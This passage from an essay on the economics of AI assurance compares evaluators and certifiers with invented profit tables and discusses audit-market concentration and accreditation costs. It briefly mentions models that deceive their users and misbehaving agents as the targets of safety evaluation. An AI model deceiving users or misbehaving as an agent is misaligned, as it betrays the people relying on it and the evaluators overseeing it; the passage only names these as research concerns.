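Goodfire is also a weaker test than Apollo of the idea that software sales can support frontier assurance. Goodfire both researches and sells interpretability, so income from a drug company could pay for methods that later help to explain a frontier model. But a drug company wants to know what a model has learned about biology, while a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users. If nearly all its income came from biology work, Goodfire would be under strong pressure to hire for that work. Apollo's customers, by contrast, pay to catch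 misbehaving agents, which is close to what its researchers study.

### Three suppliers lose their largest client

The accounts below, for three invented firms, illustrate the benefit of a mixed business. All amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

The evaluator has five frontier laboratories as clients, and the largest pays it 5.25. The certifier has 400 small clients, which pay $25,000 on average and cost $15,000 each to serve. Its largest client pays $100,000. The certifier has lower fixed costs than the evaluator because it does no frontier research. The third firm does both jobs for the same clients and saves 0.7 by sharing management and security.

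| | Evaluator | Certifier | Firm doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 17.50 | 10.00 | 27.50 |
| Cost of doing the work | 10.00 | 6.00 | 16.00 |
| Fixed costs | 6.00 | 3.20 | 8.50 |
| **Profit** | **1.50** | **0.80** | **3.00** |
| Largest client's share of income | 30% | 1% | 19% |
| Profit after the largest client leaves | −0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| The same, if staff who served it stay for the year | −3.75 | 0.70 | −2.25 |

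Losing one client turns the evaluator's comfortable profit into a loss but barely affects the certifier. The combined firm stays profitable only if it can cut costs at once or find other work for the staff. Finding other work may be hard, since an expert on deceptive models may not be much use to a payroll company that wants a certificate. If the firm keeps the idle staff, it loses 2.25 in the first year and would need savings or a patient investor to survive until it found another laboratory as a client.

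The combined firm also still gets 19% of its income from its largest client, above the 15% threshold in accountants' rules. To reach 15%, it would need to raise its total income to 35 by adding another 300 small clients.

After the loss, the certifier and the combined firm make almost the same profit, although the combined firm has more than twice the income and far more risk. Someone who cared only about money would rather own the certifier. The main reason to run the combined firm is to keep frontier evaluation going when the laboratories alone won't support it.

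Having many small clients protects a firm such as the certifier well against one customer's decision, but poorly against anything that affects all of them. If a competitor forced the certifier to cut its prices by 8%, it would lose its whole profit of 0.8. It would also lose that profit if 80 of its clients decided that they no longer needed a certificate, perhaps because a government had postponed a law.

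The combined firm's two sources of income depend on the same reputation, so a scandal could reduce both at once. If a certified product failed badly, the firm might lose 80 small clients and its largest laboratory client in the same month. That would turn its profit of 3.0 into a loss of 0.05, even if it cut staff immediately.

### What the Big Four show about size

Financial auditing shows how concentrated an assurance market can become. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit most of the world's largest companies. Britain's competition authority reported in 2019 that they carried out 97% of audits in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London.

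The Big Four accounting firms have several advantages over smaller auditors. A multinational needs an auditor with staff in every country where it operates. Large firms can also withstand lawsuits, and investors know their names. If something goes wrong, a board may be blamed for hiring a little-known auditor, but it can defend hiring PwC as standard practice. Large clients also want an auditor with experience of large audits, and the Big Four have nearly all of that experience because they do nearly all of those audits.

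Reputation and access reinforce each other in frontier AI as well. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo builds on earlier joint research, and METR had assessed several developers' models before it began to work inside Anthropic. A newcomer may be refused access because it lacks this experience, which it can't get without access. Developers also grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on their "good side", as one expert put it in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An established evaluator can risk an argument with a developer more easily than a newcomer can, because people would notice if the developer stopped working with it.

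METR and Apollo are tiny compared with the big accounting firms. Their position shows that the advantage in frontier work comes from reputation and a track record, which a small nonprofit can have. A supplier's size should matter more when it sells to deployers. A bank that already pays KPMG for other work can add an AI assessment without approving a new supplier, and KPMG can spread the cost of training and insurance over thousands of clients.

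Concentration also limits customers' choice. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. Independence rules restrict the advice a firm can sell to a company it audits, so a large company may have only one or two of the four free to bid for its audit. Frontier developers could have even less choice if the few credible evaluators also sell them software or consulting.

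The British authority wanted most large companies to appoint two auditors jointly, one from outside the Big Four, so that smaller firms could gain experience. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum similarly tells developers to embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI's use of four assessors fits that pattern. If other developers did the same, more specialists would stay in business, though each would get a smaller share of the work.

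### How a careless certifier can undercut a careful one

Large firms may not win all the work from deployers, because a cheap certifier can undercut them. The careful certifier in the accounts above spends $15,000 on each job and needs another $8,000 from each client for fixed costs, so it can't charge less than $23,000 for long. A careless one with the same fixed costs might spend $4,000 on each job, mostly on paperwork, and charge $12,000. To a client that only wants a certificate to show its customers, the two certificates will look similar, and the careless firm's costs about half as much.

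There are already signs of poor quality. The UK government cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measurements that could cause harm. The figure covers tools, not certifiers, but a careless certifier could easily use one of these tools and report a good score.

Accreditation could help if the accreditor checks the work properly. The careless firm saves $11,000 on each job, or $4.4 million a year with 400 clients. If losing its accreditation would cost it $10 million in future profits, carelessness would still pay unless the accreditor had at least a 44% chance each year of catching the firm and striking it off. Repeating a sample of the tests might achieve that, but a yearly visit to look at documents probably wouldn't.

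### What accreditation would change for small suppliers

Accreditation is harder for a small supplier to afford than for a large one. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year in fees, staff time and record-keeping. That is $500 per client for a certifier with 400 clients, but $10,000 per client for a newcomer with 20, or 40% of a $25,000 fee. The newcomer must also pay before it has won the clients whose fees would cover the cost, and accreditation may never give it an advantage.

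The UK government worries that certifying the methods AI assurance firms use could shut out small firms, and it has looked at a similar problem in cybersecurity. Getting a product certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for judging the security of computer products, took six months to a year on average, and a 2021 survey found that the cost deterred many firms.

Accreditation could also help newcomers a great deal. A startup without a hundred years of audits or a series of published reports on Claude could still show buyers that an official body had tested its work. A hospital that would otherwise never have considered an unknown firm might then at least ask it for a price. Accreditation would help good but unknown suppliers most, and METR or KPMG least, because buyers already trust them.

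The effect of certification on small suppliers would depend on its details. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 people who work on AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees supported accreditation and certification but disagreed about who should grant them, and some warned that certification might not make practices consistent enough to raise standards. The paper recommends certifying individuals in separate "tracks", so that someone could qualify in, for example, testing hiring software without studying the rest of the field. A small specialist would then pay only for the qualification it needed.

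Certifying people also helps new firms, because staff keep their qualifications when they leave an employer. Three certified auditors could leave a large firm, set up their own and show clients their certificates on the first day. If the scheme accredited firms instead, they would have to get accreditation for the new firm first.

The British government is starting with the professionals who do assurance work. It plans a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills they need, followed later by a certification or registration scheme. It also set up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026. The fund could help a few small firms through their first years, but at £500,000 each it would support only 22.

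Partnership on AI wants oversight bodies to assess assurers' competence regularly, keep public registers and publish the results of disciplinary cases. This would make it harder for a careless firm to find new clients after being caught. Partnership on AI also wants assurers to be required to carry professional insurance once insurers offer enough of it. That would protect clients, but small firms could be unable to get cover if insurers exclude AI risks from their policies.

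An accreditation scheme that relied mainly on fees, insurance and paperwork would suit large firms and do little to keep out careless ones, which could still complete the forms. Practical examinations would cost the accreditor more, but they would let a good firm with six employees prove that it can find faults a larger competitor misses.
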